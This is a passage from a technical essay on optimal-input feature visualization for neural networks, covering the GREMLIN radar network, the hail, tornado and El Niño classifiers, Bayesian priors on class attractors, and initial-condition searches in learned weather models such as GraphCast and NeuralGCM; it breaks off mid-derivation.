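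Hilburn and colleagues trained the network on 1,798 images from April to June 2019 and tested it on 448 from July. They chose regions and times with many reports of tornadoes, hail or damaging wind. Strong echoes were still rare. On a scale where $y = 1$ stands for 60 dBZ, the frequency of a value falls roughly as $e^{-5y}$, and a network trained on the ordinary squared error underestimated the high values. They therefore weighted the error at each pixel by its true reflectivity:

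$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,b\,y_j^{\,c}}\,(\hat{y}_j - y_j)^2 ,$$

where $y_j$ is the true value and $\hat{y}_j$ the estimate. They tried a range of values for $b$ and $c$ and chose $b = 5$ and $c = 4$, which came closest to predicting echoes of each strength as often as they occur. With these values, an error at 30 dBZ counts 1.4 times as much as one at 0 dBZ, an error at 45 dBZ about 5 times and an error at 60 dBZ about 148 times. The typical error on the test images was 5.3 dBZ. An optimal input for a high reflectivity aims at the upper end of this scale, where the training data contain the fewest examples.

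### The failed search

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn (2020) tried optimal input on the radar task, but "it always yielded adversarial examples rather than physically meaningful results". They suspect that the method is better suited to classification, because different classes might have "dominant patterns that act as attractors for the optimal input", while typical image-to-image tasks might have nothing equivalent. They cite earlier work by McGovern and others on weather classifiers as an example of success, and add that they are still investigating. The quotations are from the published version of their article, *Evaluation, Tuning, and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Working with Images*, and the wording in the preprint is almost the same.

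The article does not state which number they maximized, what seed they used, whether they used regularizers or how many runs "always" refers to, and it shows none of the resulting images. Photo classifiers also give unrecognizable results when the search starts from noise without a regularizer, and adversarial examples in the strict sense when it starts from a real image. If they ran the search in either of these ways, the failure would be weak evidence about image outputs. It would be stronger evidence if they had used a full set of regularizers, adapted to satellite data, and had tried several seeds and objectives.

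The GREMLIN group cites Olah and colleagues for the method. *Peering Inside the Black Box of Machine Learning for Earth Science*, a set of lecture slides by Ebert-Uphoff (2021), describes a search that starts from either a random image or a real sample. The slides also list Lucid, a software package that implements the methods of Olah and colleagues. So the group knew where to find good regularizers, but this doesn't establish that they applied them to GREMLIN. The method would also have needed changes, because its colour correction is made for photographs, and GREMLIN's channels are infrared temperatures and lightning.

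Hilburn and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the gradients such a search would follow. To find out which part of the receptive field matters in practice, they computed the gradient of an output pixel with respect to the input. Such gradients tend to be noisy, so they averaged them over 100 copies of the input with strong random noise added. Even in the averages, a few isolated pixels stood out, and their number and position could change with the sample, the output pixel and the added noise. Hilburn and colleagues advise against reading special meaning into these pixels, but nothing prevents gradient ascent without a regularizer from following them.

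The article by Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn contains a second possible explanation, which concerns the input instead of the output. In a passage on receptive fields, they write that feature visualization is harder for weather images because clouds, atmospheric rivers and ocean eddies have no crisp boundaries. Ebert-Uphoff adds in slides that weather systems have few distinct parts like eyes, ears and noses. If this is the cause, the method should also struggle on a network that sorts satellite images into classes, but it might work on one that turns photographs into other images. GREMLIN differs from a photo classifier in both its input and its output, so the method's failure on it fits either explanation. GREMLIN was also trained on fewer than 2,000 images, a tiny fraction of the number used for ImageNet classifiers.

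The group does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. *On the Interpretation of Neural Networks Trained for Meteorological Applications* (Ebert-Uphoff, 2020), a workshop talk from October 2020, presents three tools for understanding GREMLIN. Optimal input is not among them, though one of the three is a different kind of search for inputs that produce a high output.

### A search over storm shapes

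In this search, Hilburn varied a simple drawing of a thunderstorm instead of individual pixels. Seen from above, a thunderstorm has a wide, cold anvil, where the cloud spreads out at the top, and often a small dome called an overshooting top, where the strongest updraft pushes through. The drawing represents each of them by an elliptical Gaussian, an oval bump that is highest in the middle. With $k = o$ for the outer shape (the anvil) and $k = i$ for the inner one (the overshooting top), the formula is

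$$T_k = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\hat{x}_k^2}{2S_k^2} + \frac{\hat{y}_k^2}{2(S_k\alpha_k)^2}\right)^{p_k}\right], \qquad T = A_o T_o + A_i T_i ,$$

where the coordinates are measured from the centre $(x_{0,k},\, y_{0,k})$ of each oval and rotated by an angle $\theta_k$:

$$\hat{x}_k = (x - x_{0,k})\cos\theta_k - (y - y_{0,k})\sin\theta_k ,$$

$$\hat{y}_k = (x - x_{0,k})\sin\theta_k + (y - y_{0,k})\cos\theta_k .$$

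The size is $S_k$, the ratio of the axes is $\alpha_k$ and the amplitude is $A_k$. The exponent $p_k$ controls the sharpness of the edge. At a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,S_k$ from the centre along the first axis, the bump has fallen to 37% of its peak whatever the exponent. From 90% to 110% of that distance, it falls from 44% to 30% of its peak when $p_k = 1$, which gives an ordinary bell curve. When $p_k = 8$, it falls from 83% to 1% over the same range, so the oval has a nearly flat top and a steep edge.

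Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn report testing a grid of more than 45,000 settings of the drawing's 14 parameters, seven for each oval. For each setting, they fed the drawing to the network as the 10.3-micrometre channel and recorded the highest reflectivity in the output. Two values per parameter would give 16,384 combinations and three would give almost 4.8 million, so the grid must have been coarse or left some parameters fixed.

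In all the strongest inputs, both ovals had very sharp edges, and the inner one was much smaller than the outer one and lay near its rim. The response increased with sharpness. Hilburn and colleagues found that an echo of 35 dBZ appeared only if the anvil's exponent was at least 1 or the overshooting top's was very large, around 8. In a related test, Hilburn rotated an oval twice as long as it was wide, and the response peaked near 150 and 330 degrees, which are the same orientation because they are half a turn apart. Ebert-Uphoff suggests in slides that this preferred orientation reflects the usual wind shear in the training data.

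A separate experiment supports the finding about edges. Hilburn and colleagues retrained GREMLIN with single-pixel filters, so that each estimate depended on one pixel alone. Given only the 10.3-micrometre channel, this version detected none of the echoes above 35 dBZ in a typical test image, while a network with the normal filters and the same channel detected 24% of them. Information from neighbouring pixels therefore improves GREMLIN's estimates on real storms, so its preference for sharp edges is not just a product of the synthetic ones.

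The search may not show that GREMLIN responds only to realistic storms. Inputs that produced weak responses tended to look physically implausible, and Hilburn and colleagues concluded that the network had learned what overshooting tops look like. But the formula can draw only one or two ovals, so the search could not have found static, however strongly GREMLIN might respond to it. Hilburn and colleagues acknowledge that a "cleverly constructed counterexample" might still fool the network. Soon afterwards, Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn reported adversarial examples for a slightly earlier version of GREMLIN. These seem to be such counterexamples, although neither paper makes the connection.

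The results of the two searches are therefore compatible. If the objective was one output pixel, the failed search could change up to 10,000 input values, 2,500 in each of four channels, while the successful one could adjust at most 14 numbers. The failed search could also have reached the ovals, so its true maximum for the same objective is at least as high. The article gives no output values for the adversarial examples, so it is unclear whether they exceeded the synthetic storm. Still, the comparison shows that a network that outputs an image can have an interpretable strongest input within a limited family of images. The formula produces the general storm-like look, and GREMLIN accounts for the sharp edges and the small top near the rim.

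### Lightning as the easiest way to raise the output

The search over storm shapes varied only an infrared channel, so it left out lightning, the input with the strongest effect on GREMLIN. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn found this effect with saliency maps, which show the gradient of a chosen output at a real image. In their main example, a pixel in a storm on 3 July 2019, adding lightning nearby was the most efficient way to raise the output. The maps were almost identical for every other sample they examined.

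This sensitivity has a good physical reason. Hilburn and colleagues cite simple scaling arguments that the lightning flash rate over land grows as the fifth power of updraft speed, and reflectivity as the twelfth power of updraft speed. Reflectivity then grows as the flash rate to the power 12/5, so doubling the flash rate corresponds to an increase of about 7 dBZ. Lightning also marks strong updrafts that a wide anvil hides from the infrared channels. For the strongest echoes, the networks with single-pixel filters and no lightning channel had errors of up to 25 dBZ. Adding lightning reduced this to 15 dBZ, and the full network, which also uses neighbouring pixels, reduced it to 12 dBZ.

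An optimal-input search that starts from an image takes its first step in the direction given by that image's saliency map. A search from a real storm would therefore probably begin by adding lightning around the chosen pixel. The objective doesn't require a cloud underneath that could produce the lightning, so the result could be physically impossible and still reflect something the network uses. This may be part of what Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn saw, but without pictures of their results, this is a guess.

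They got a fuller account from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the value of an output pixel and traces it back through the network. At each layer, the version they used divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contribute 6, 2 and −3, they receive 7.5, 2.5 and 0. The result is a map of the input pixels that account for the estimate.

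LRP showed that when there is strong lightning near the output pixel, the network relies on the locations of the lightning, often in the infrared channels as well. Without lightning, it relies mostly on cold cloud tops and cloud edges, and if neither is present, its estimate is close to zero. Hilburn and colleagues tested the role of lightning by setting that channel to zero in one sample. The relevance moved to sharp temperature changes in the infrared channels, and they saw the same behaviour in many other samples.

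The saliency maps did not highlight the cold cloud tops or the edges because they show how the output would respond to a small change in the input, and near almost any real storm, adding lightning changes the output most. LRP instead shows which parts of the existing image contributed to the estimate. An optimal-input search uses gradients, as saliency maps do, at least at first, so even a readable result might have shown only the lightning.

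LRP has limits too. Its developers designed it for classification, and Hilburn and colleagues recommend reading the maps for general trends rather than pixel by pixel. *Understanding Spatial Context in Convolutional Neural Networks using Explainable Methods* (2023) replaces the convolutional network with a regression model on hand-built features, which makes the relationship between input and output explicit. This model revealed several strategies that the earlier explanations of GREMLIN had missed. The paper also cautions that such explanations offer no guarantee of how the network will respond to new kinds of input.

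## Whether classes act as attractors

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn suspected, when discussing GREMLIN, that classes have dominant patterns that attract the search and that image outputs usually don't. Testing the first claim requires only classifiers. If it is right, searches for one class from many different seeds should end near the same pattern, and a person should recognize that pattern as belonging to the class.

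A search can meet one of these requirements without the other. In the two-pixel classifier with a limit on length, searches from every seed end at $(0.71, -0.71)$, but this point is the filter and doesn't look like the difference between the classes. Attractors don't depend on classes either. Erhan and colleagues found that most of their nine seeds led to roughly the same pattern in networks trained without labels. In the ordinary ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues studied, which was trained with class labels, the results often still resembled the starting image. But both groups maximized hidden units, so their results don't show what happens when the objective is the class itself.

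### The class and the prior

Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that an image $x$ belongs to class $c$, which is what a classifier estimates. Let $p(x)$ be the density of $x$ among all images, and $p(x \mid c)$ its density among the members of the class. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x \mid c) + \log p(c).$$

The last term does not depend on the image, so maximizing the left side is the same as maximizing $p(x \mid c)$, whose peaks are the most typical members of the class. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) use this argument in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* to justify replacing the usual penalty on pixel size with a model of $p(x)$. If $p(x \mid c)$ has a single peak, the search has a single attractor, which is the kind of dominant pattern Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn had in mind.

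An image with one pixel is enough to see what each term contributes. Suppose that there are two equally common classes, and that the pixel value follows a bell curve with variance 1 around −1 in one class and around +1 in the other. The log-odds of the upper class are

$$\log\frac{p(+\mid x)}{p(-\mid x)} = -\frac{(x-1)^2}{2} + \frac{(x+1)^2}{2} = 2x ,$$

and they grow without limit. The probability of the upper class is 0.88 at $x = 1$ and 0.998 at $x = 3$, and it is still rising at $x = 100$, a value that practically never occurs in either class.

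If two searches start at −5 and 10 and the objective is the log-odds, both move up by the same amount at every step, so they stay 15 apart. If the objective is $\log p(+\mid x)$, the gradient is $2/(1+e^{2x})$, which is almost zero when $x$ is above 3. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the lower search has risen to about 3, while the upper one has hardly moved from 10. The class is not an attractor under either objective.

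Adding the prior changes this. The sum is

$$\log p(+\mid x) + \log p(x) = -\frac{(x-1)^2}{2} + \text{constant},$$

with its only peak at +1, the average member of the class. Each step of size 0.1 now removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and after 100 steps both searches are at +1 for all practical purposes. The prior alone would not have led them there, because $p(x)$ peaks at 0, halfway between the classes, where the classifier is undecided. At +1 the classifier's gradient is 0.24 and the prior's is −0.24, and the two cancel. The attractor thus needs the prior as well as the class.

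A wrong prior can also create an attractor. If the penalty $\lambda x^2$ replaces the prior, the objective $2x - \lambda x^2$ peaks at $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ the peak is at 1, which happens to be the right answer, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ every seed ends at 10. Agreement between seeds may therefore come from the regularizer.

The choice between scores and probabilities also matters here. Adding the correct $\log p(x)$ to the log-odds instead of the log-probability moves the peak from 1 to almost 3, because the log-odds give inputs an extra reward for being unlike the other class. This fits a remark in *Feature Visualization* that probabilities can be a principled objective when a generative model regularizes the search very strongly.

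A peak is the most probable single image, which may not look like an ordinary member of the class. If the images in a class have 10,000 pixels that each vary independently with variance 1, the peak is the average image, but almost every real member lies at a distance of about 100 from it, and the attractor would look smoother than any of them. The derivation also isn't specific to classes, because Bayes' rule holds for any event $c$, including "more than 20 mm of rain".

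Montavon and colleagues tried three priors on a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits: a squared penalty on the distance from the average image of the class, a learned density, and a learned image generator. The network classified every result with full certainty, but only the learned priors gave sharp, realistic digits. Maximizing a class output did not produce a convincing digit even when the squared penalty pulled the search towards the average image of the correct class.

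Montavon and colleagues advise using a slightly weak prior to check a model, such as one that merely favours natural colours, because a prior that fits its training data too closely may hide the model's mistakes. When the goal is to learn about a concept that the model already predicts correctly, they consider a weak prior the greater danger, since it lets the search move far from the data.

### Whether a classifier contains its own prior

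For photo classifiers, rather crude regularizers often suffice, which raises the possibility that the network itself supplies part of the prior. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, propose a reading of the class scores that would allow this. They treat the scores as the logarithm of a joint density of images and classes:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}{Z},$$

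where $Z$ is the constant that makes everything add up to one. Dividing the first expression by the second gives back the softmax, so the reading agrees with the classifier's probabilities. If the classes are equally common, $S_c(x)$ equals $\log p(x \mid c)$ apart from a constant.

On this reading, a search that maximizes a class score needs no separate prior. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude that Simonyan and colleagues were finding the peaks of this implicit density when they maximized scores. They also compare the random shifts in later methods to Langevin sampling, which samples from a density by gradient ascent with noise added at each step.

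The difficulty is that training a classifier does not determine the density. As noted earlier, adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It also multiplies the implicit density by $e^{g(x)}$, and this can move the peaks anywhere. In the one-pixel example, the following three pairs of scores give exactly the same, perfect classifier:

| Score of the upper class | Score of the lower class | Where the search for the upper class ends |
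|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $-x$ | nowhere, it runs off to infinity |
| $x - x^2/2$ | $-x - x^2/2$ | at 1, the average member |
| $x - (x-7)^2/2$ | $-x - (x-7)^2/2$ | at 8, far from either class |

The scores in the first row do not define a density, because $Z$ would be infinite. A real network's architecture, its starting weights and any penalties used in training determine which row it resembles.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this freedom on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. It alters the network so that the scores change but the probabilities do not, then computes heatmaps that should mark the position of a soccer ball. The heatmaps based on probabilities do not change, while those based on scores now highlight the upper left corner. Because this result required deliberately altering the network, it shows only that a good classifier can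 have misleading scores.

A classifier can be deliberately trained to model the density of its inputs, $p(x)$. *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics* (2023) splits the joint objective into $\log p(c \mid x)$, which ordinary classifier training covers, and $\log p(x)$, which needs a separate training procedure. Grathwohl and colleagues report that a classifier trained on the joint density could generate images that rivalled those of the best image generators of the time. The density in that case has peaks near realistic images because of the extra training on $p(x)$.

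Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary classifiers show any structure at all, given that they could be arbitrary. Their hypothesis is that normal training happens to bring the implicit density close to the real one. To test it, they changed this closeness on purpose, using a method called score matching, which minimizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\operatorname{tr}\,\nabla^2 S_c(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla S_c(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

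over the training images. The second term favours small gradients at those images, and the first favours scores that curve downwards around them. A point with no gradient and downward curvature is a peak, so this penalty comes close to building attractors into the network. It also separates the three classifiers in the table. Averaged over the upper class, $J$ is 0.5 for the first, −0.5 for the second and 24 for the third.

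Srinivas and Fleuret tested an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Bringing the network's implicit density closer to that of the data made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, and moving it further away did the opposite. Bringing it closer also lowered accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% in the main score-matched network. The classes stayed the same, so the differences must come from the density. Ordinary training may have a milder form of the same effect, but this is still a conjecture. If it is correct, a readable optimal input may reveal more about the implicit density than about how the network distinguishes classes, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that such images may be of limited use for interpreting classifiers.

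### Optimal storms

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn cite *Making the Black Box More Transparent* (McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that the method works with classes. The paper applies the method to two weather networks, which are classifiers because each gives a probability for a yes-or-no question.

The hail network predicts whether a simulated thunderstorm will produce hail at least 25 mm across. Its input is a 32-by-32 grid centred on the storm, with temperature, dewpoint, two wind components and the height of the pressure surface at three levels of the atmosphere. The search started from all zeros, which represents the average storm because the inputs are measured in standard deviations from the training average.

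The result made meteorological sense. Warm, moist air flows into the storm at the two lower levels, and the winds in the inflow region turn clockwise with height, which favours right-moving supercells, a type of long-lived rotating storm. The 850 hPa surface, roughly 1.5 km up, is higher than average, and the 700 and 500 hPa surfaces are lower. McGovern and colleagues associate this with temperature falling rapidly with height, which strengthens updrafts.

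The storm as a whole may still be less realistic than its separate features. In air that is close to hydrostatic balance, warm layers are thicker than cold ones. If the warm air at 850 and 700 hPa lies in the same place as the height changes, the layer between the two surfaces would be both warmer and thinner than average. The objective doesn't include this relation, so it wouldn't prevent such a combination.

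McGovern and colleagues adapted the hail result from *Interpretable deep learning for spatial analysis of severe hailstorms* (2019), by Gagne and others, so the two papers count as one success. Gagne and others also report that the network had combined information about the storm and its surroundings in a way consistent with what is known about hail growth. However, the published picture is limited evidence for an attractor, because it shows the end of a search from a single seed that was already the average of the data.

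With the tornado network, the seeds were real storms. McGovern and colleagues lowered the predicted tornado probability of storms the network rated highly. They also took the 100 tornado-producing storms with the lowest predicted probabilities and raised those from nearly zero to nearly one. The search changed reflectivity by up to 40 dBZ, and the output was not always realistic. Lagerquist, McGovern and colleagues also warn about unrealistic output in *Interpretation of Deep-learning Models for Prediction of Tornadogenesis*, a poster on the same work. McGovern and colleagues list as one disadvantage of the method that the answer "depends heavily on initial seed".

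Judging by rotation, the search does not seem to have made the low-rated storms resemble the storms that the network rates highest. In the composite of these 100 low-rated storms, the peak vorticity, a measure of rotation, is 0.5 to 1 per thousand seconds, about a tenth of the peak in the composite of the best-rated storms. The search changed vorticity by only about 1 per thousand seconds. The edited storms therefore got a tornado probability near one with much less rotation than the highest-rated unedited storms.

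This behaviour matches the one-pixel search on $\log p(+\mid x)$, which nearly stops once the probability is high, wherever the search has got to. The behaviour is only moderate evidence against an attractor, because a search that maximized the score before the final squashing function might have continued towards one. McGovern and colleagues point out that sensitivity to the seed can be useful, since different seeds give different answers. But the paper that the conjecture cites for its successful classifier describes the opposite of what an attractor would produce.

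### The El Niño map

Ebert-Uphoff had seen a better case for attractors in her own work with Toms and Barnes. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (Toms, 2019) trained a network to tell El Niño from La Niña, the warm and cold phases of a climate cycle in the tropical Pacific. Its input was a monthly world map of how far sea-surface temperatures departed from normal, and it had two hidden layers with only eight units each. It classified every month correctly, including 168 that were not in the training data.

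The search started from zeros and ended in a map that closely resembled the average El Niño, in both shape and the size of the temperature changes. The match was best in the tropical Pacific and poorer elsewhere, such as in the Atlantic. Starting from random noise made no important difference. This meets both requirements of the conjecture, since the pattern is recognizable and depends little on the seed.

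But the network's design explains much of this. Each of the eight first-layer units has one weight for every point on the map, so its weights also form a map. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is always a weighted sum of these eight maps. A search that starts from zeros can therefore produce only weighted sums of these eight fixed maps, although the input has up to 64,800 values. If the search starts from noise, any part of the noise that is not a weighted sum of these maps stays in the image unchanged. The results from noise and from zeros can look alike only if this leftover noise is faint compared with what the search adds.

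Toms also heavily penalized large weights in the first layer so that the network would use more of the map. The labels came from the Niño 3.4 index, the average temperature anomaly in a box that covers less than 1% of the world map. A network could get the right answer from that box alone, and its filter would then cover only the box. The optimal input shows the whole El Niño pattern because the penalty favored spreading the weights over all the regions that warm and cool with the box. A penalty on the weights also turned the filter towards the pattern in the two-pixel example.

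The two classes come from a continuous index. Months above 0.5 count as El Niño, those below −0.5 count as La Niña, and the rest are left out. Toms also computed the linear regression of the temperature at each point on the index, and the resulting map resembled the optimal input. The regression therefore finds much the same dominant pattern without using classes.

In a second experiment, the network used ocean temperatures to predict whether the air temperature at a spot near the west coast of North America would be above or below normal about two months later. The classes again came from dividing a continuous quantity. The network was right only 67% of the time, but the optimal input still highlighted the tropical and North Pacific, two regions that earlier studies had linked to temperatures there. For longer forecasts, up to six months ahead, the optimal inputs again resembled maps from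 linear regression. When the network instead received ocean temperatures from the same time as the air temperature or from two months afterwards, the optimal input emphasized the North Pacific, while the regression map still highlighted the tropics.

The hail label is also a threshold, on the maximum hail size in the simulation. Of the four tasks, only tornado prediction starts from an event that either happens or doesn't, and it is the one in which the search depended on the seed. If a regression network's output were a rising function $h$ of a classifier's probability $p$, its gradient would be $h'(p)\,\nabla p$, which points in the same direction as $\nabla p$ at every input. Searches on the two networks would then follow the same path, differing only in step length. Separately trained networks will not match this closely, but these tasks are still a poor test of whether having a class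 matters.

The method worked on sea-surface temperatures even though they have no sharp outlines, which is some evidence against the other explanation for GREMLIN's failure, that weather images lack crisp shapes. It helped that the warm water of an El Niño is always in roughly the same part of the map, so the average of many examples is itself a clear picture. Storms have no fixed place, but McGovern and colleagues had centred each grid on the storm and, for the tornado network, rotated it so that the storm always moved to the right.

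### Several patterns in one class

Even with a perfect prior, a class has a single attractor only if its density has a single peak. Suppose a class consists of two equally common types, with pixel values centered on −3 and +3, each with variance 1. Its density has two peaks, and gradient ascent climbs to the peak on the same side of zero as the seed. The density at the class average, 0, is 1/45 of the density at either peak.

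El Niño comes in two types, with the strongest warming in either the eastern or the central Pacific. In Toms's study, the search for an optimal input found a single, stable pattern that merged the two. Yet layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network did distinguish them, relying on the eastern Pacific for eastern events and on the central Pacific for central ones. Toms warns that an optimal input may combine several patterns in this way whenever different causes lead to the same outcome.

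The hail network shows a similar variety. In its last convolutional layer, one unit responds to rounded, rotating storms, another to long, bow-shaped storms, and a third to short-lived storms with little rotation. All three types can produce large hail. The search that started from zeros returned one storm, with winds that favour rotating storms.

For photographs, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used different seeds to produce different pictures of the same class in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). They grouped the images of a class into clusters, ten in their main comparison, and started each search from the average of images in one cluster. The search often did not follow the object outlines that remained in the blurry average, and filled in other details, sometimes at another scale, that suited the seed's colours. The seed thus seems to set the colour layout while the network determines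 the objects, although Nguyen and colleagues do not regard these observations as conclusive. *Feature Visualization* reports that this approach has had limited success.

*Feature Visualization* finds variety without special seeds by optimizing several images at once and rewarding them for being different. For image $a$, let $G_a$ be a matrix that records how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responds at the same positions, which is a rough description of the image's texture. The search adds to its objective the term

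$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot \operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert},$$

where vec writes a matrix as one long list. The term is highest when the textures have as little in common as possible.

The search produced several kinds of balls for one hidden unit of GoogLeNet, and cats, foxes and cars for another. A third unit had seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because its ordinary optimal input showed eyes and downward curves. Some of the more varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour, supported this.

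These are hidden units, and pushing the images to differ can itself add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes. Still, the images strongly activate the unit while looking quite different from one another, and an ordinary search generally returns only one of them. So if ordinary searches from many seeds return the same picture, it may just be the easiest of several to reach.

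## What changes when the output is an image

In the linear two-pixel model, the classifier and the regression had the same weights and therefore the same optimal input. If image outputs are harder to search, something else about them must be responsible. No output unit stands for the image as a whole, so we have to choose which number to maximize. A single output pixel depends on only part of the input, and its value often has no upper limit. Many different inputs may produce the same value, and one input channel may raise it far more easily than the others.

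Learned weather models offer a good test. Such a model takes maps of the present atmosphere and predicts the maps some hours later, which become its next input. GraphCast moves forward six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes. A computer can calculate how any number in the forecast depends on every value in the starting maps, and change those values by gradient steps. Meteorologists call this optimizing the initial conditions. It is an optimal-input search that starts from real weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations.

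### One pixel, a region or a whole image

Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, sought a more severe version of the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest of North America by maximizing the region's mean temperature near the ground over five days. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, studied the same event but aimed to reproduce the weather that actually occurred. They reduced GraphCast's ten-day forecast error by 85%, and by more than 90% over the Pacific Northwest. The objective can also be a storm's path. Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Extremes on Rewind*, cite a search that steered Hurricane Fiona towards the track of Superstorm Sandy.

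The choice of objective also affects how noisy the optimal input is. For example, a network might work on a single row of pixels and compute each output pixel as three times the input pixel in the same place minus its two neighbours. The weights for one output pixel are (−1, 3, −1), so its optimal input is a bright pixel with a dark pixel on either side. If the objective is instead the sum of ten adjacent output pixels, adding ten shifted copies of the filter gives the weights (−1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, −1). Most of the contrast between neighbouring pixels cancels out, and the optimal input is a broad bright bar with slightly exaggerated ends.

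Something similar happens in nonlinear networks. If a network consists only of convolutions that move one pixel at a time, shifting the input by one pixel shifts the output by one pixel. Apart from effects at the border, the average over a region of the output therefore equals the average of one output pixel over many shifted copies of the input, which is what a search with random shifts maximizes. With pooling, the equality is exact only for certain shifts. In a network like GREMLIN, which halves the resolution three times, these are multiples of eight pixels.

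Using a regional mean as the objective, rather than a single pixel, therefore builds in one of the standard regularizers. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn did not report which objective they used on GREMLIN, so that choice may partly explain their failure.

### The reach of one output pixel

A search on a single GREMLIN output pixel leaves most of the seed unchanged, and training further shrinks the area it changes. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn found that the influence on a central output pixel was spread out before training and concentrated near the centre afterwards. The search therefore only needs to form the part of a storm system that affects the chosen pixel.

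However, a fragment need not look adversarial. Hidden units in photo classifiers also have limited receptive fields, and a regularized search on them often gives clear textures or parts of objects. A small receptive field can explain why the result isn't a complete scene, but not why it looks like noise.

In a weather model, the region that can affect an output grows with every pass, and after several days it can cover much of the globe. Whittaker and Di Luca used NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of motion of the air and leaves other physical processes to a neural network. Their objective covered one region, yet the resulting forecast differed from the original across the hemisphere. Along the latitude circle they examined, the waves with two to five crests changed most, and the wave with three crests changed more than the others. Meteorologists associate such waves with heat waves.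 These large changes appeared in the forecast, while the starting maps differed only slightly from the seed. Much of the growth from small differences to large waves came from the equations of motion.

### An output without a ceiling

Whittaker and Di Luca minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\frac{T_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\overline{T}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\frac{(\Delta x_i)^2}{(\Delta x_{\mathrm{ref},i})^2},$$

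where $\overline{T}$ is the mean temperature over the region and the last five days of an 11-day forecast, and $\Delta x_i$ is the change to one component of the starting maps. The constants $T_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\Delta x_{\mathrm{ref},i}$ put the terms on similar scales. Raising $\overline{T}$ lowers the first term, and the second is a penalty on large changes.

The first term favours higher temperatures however hot the heat wave already is. Its slope is proportional to $1/\overline{T}^2$, so with temperatures in kelvins it is only 6% weaker at 310 K than at 300 K. The penalty and the number of steps therefore have to limit the heat. The regional temperature peaked at 37.0 °C in a run of 50 steps and at 38.9 °C in a second run of 75 steps. The objectives of the two runs differed only by an overall factor of two, which hardly affects the Adam optimizer, so most of the extra heat probably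 came from the extra steps. The search had apparently not reached a maximum after 50 steps, and there is no sign that it had after 75.

The optimized heat wave was also 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme of 75 runs with random variations in the model's learned physics. Whittaker and Di Luca measured intensity as the average excess over the region's 99th-percentile temperature. A search on a single output pixel could likewise produce values well beyond the ordinary range.

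Even so, the result does not look adversarial. It has a strong ridge of high pressure over the region, with weaker westerly winds and drier air, which fits the known causes of heat waves. The largest change to any starting temperature was about 5 K, compared with a range of 7.6 K in the random runs. The wind, humidity and pressure in the forecast also stayed within the range of those runs. It probably helped that the seed was real weather that led to a heat wave, and that the search changed the coefficients of smooth waves on the sphere, much like the Fourier coordinates that researchers use for photographs. When the search took larger steps, the starting maps changed a great deal without corresponding warming, and some simulations crashed.

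Whittaker and Di Luca recommend testing their starting maps in a conventional weather model to find out how much of the extra heat depends on NeuralGCM's biases. Until someone does, it remains a hypothesis that the 3.7 °C found in NeuralGCM could also occur in the real atmosphere.

Class scores, like image outputs, have no upper limit, so the lack of a limit does not distinguish the two. A class probability cannot exceed one, and a search that maximizes it slows down as it approaches one. A regression can have a similar stopping point if the analyst supplies a target.

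### A typical input for each value

Let $y$ be the quantity that a regression network predicts, and ask which input is the most typical of those with $y = t$. Bayes' rule has the same form as for a class:

$$\log p(x \mid y = t) = \log p(y = t \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y = t).$$

The only difference is that the first term on the right now favours inputs with the desired value instead of inputs that belong to the class.

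In the two-pixel model the signal is $s = x_1 - x_2$ and the disturbance is $d = x_2$. Fixing the signal at $t$ leaves all the images $(t + d,\, d)$. Their log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(t^2 + d^2) + \text{constant},$$

which is highest at $d = 0$. The most typical image with value $t$ is therefore $(t, 0)$, a signal of strength $t$ with no disturbance. There is one such image for every value of $t$.

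Defining a class by a threshold leads to the same image. Suppose the class contains all images with $s$ greater than a positive number $t$. The density falls as $s$ and $d$ move away from zero, so the most probable images in the class lie just above the threshold, near $(t, 0)$. Turning the regression into a yes-or-no question does not create a dominant pattern that the regression lacked.

An actual search usually tolerates small deviations from the target. If $\tau$ is the typical size of the deviation, the search minimizes

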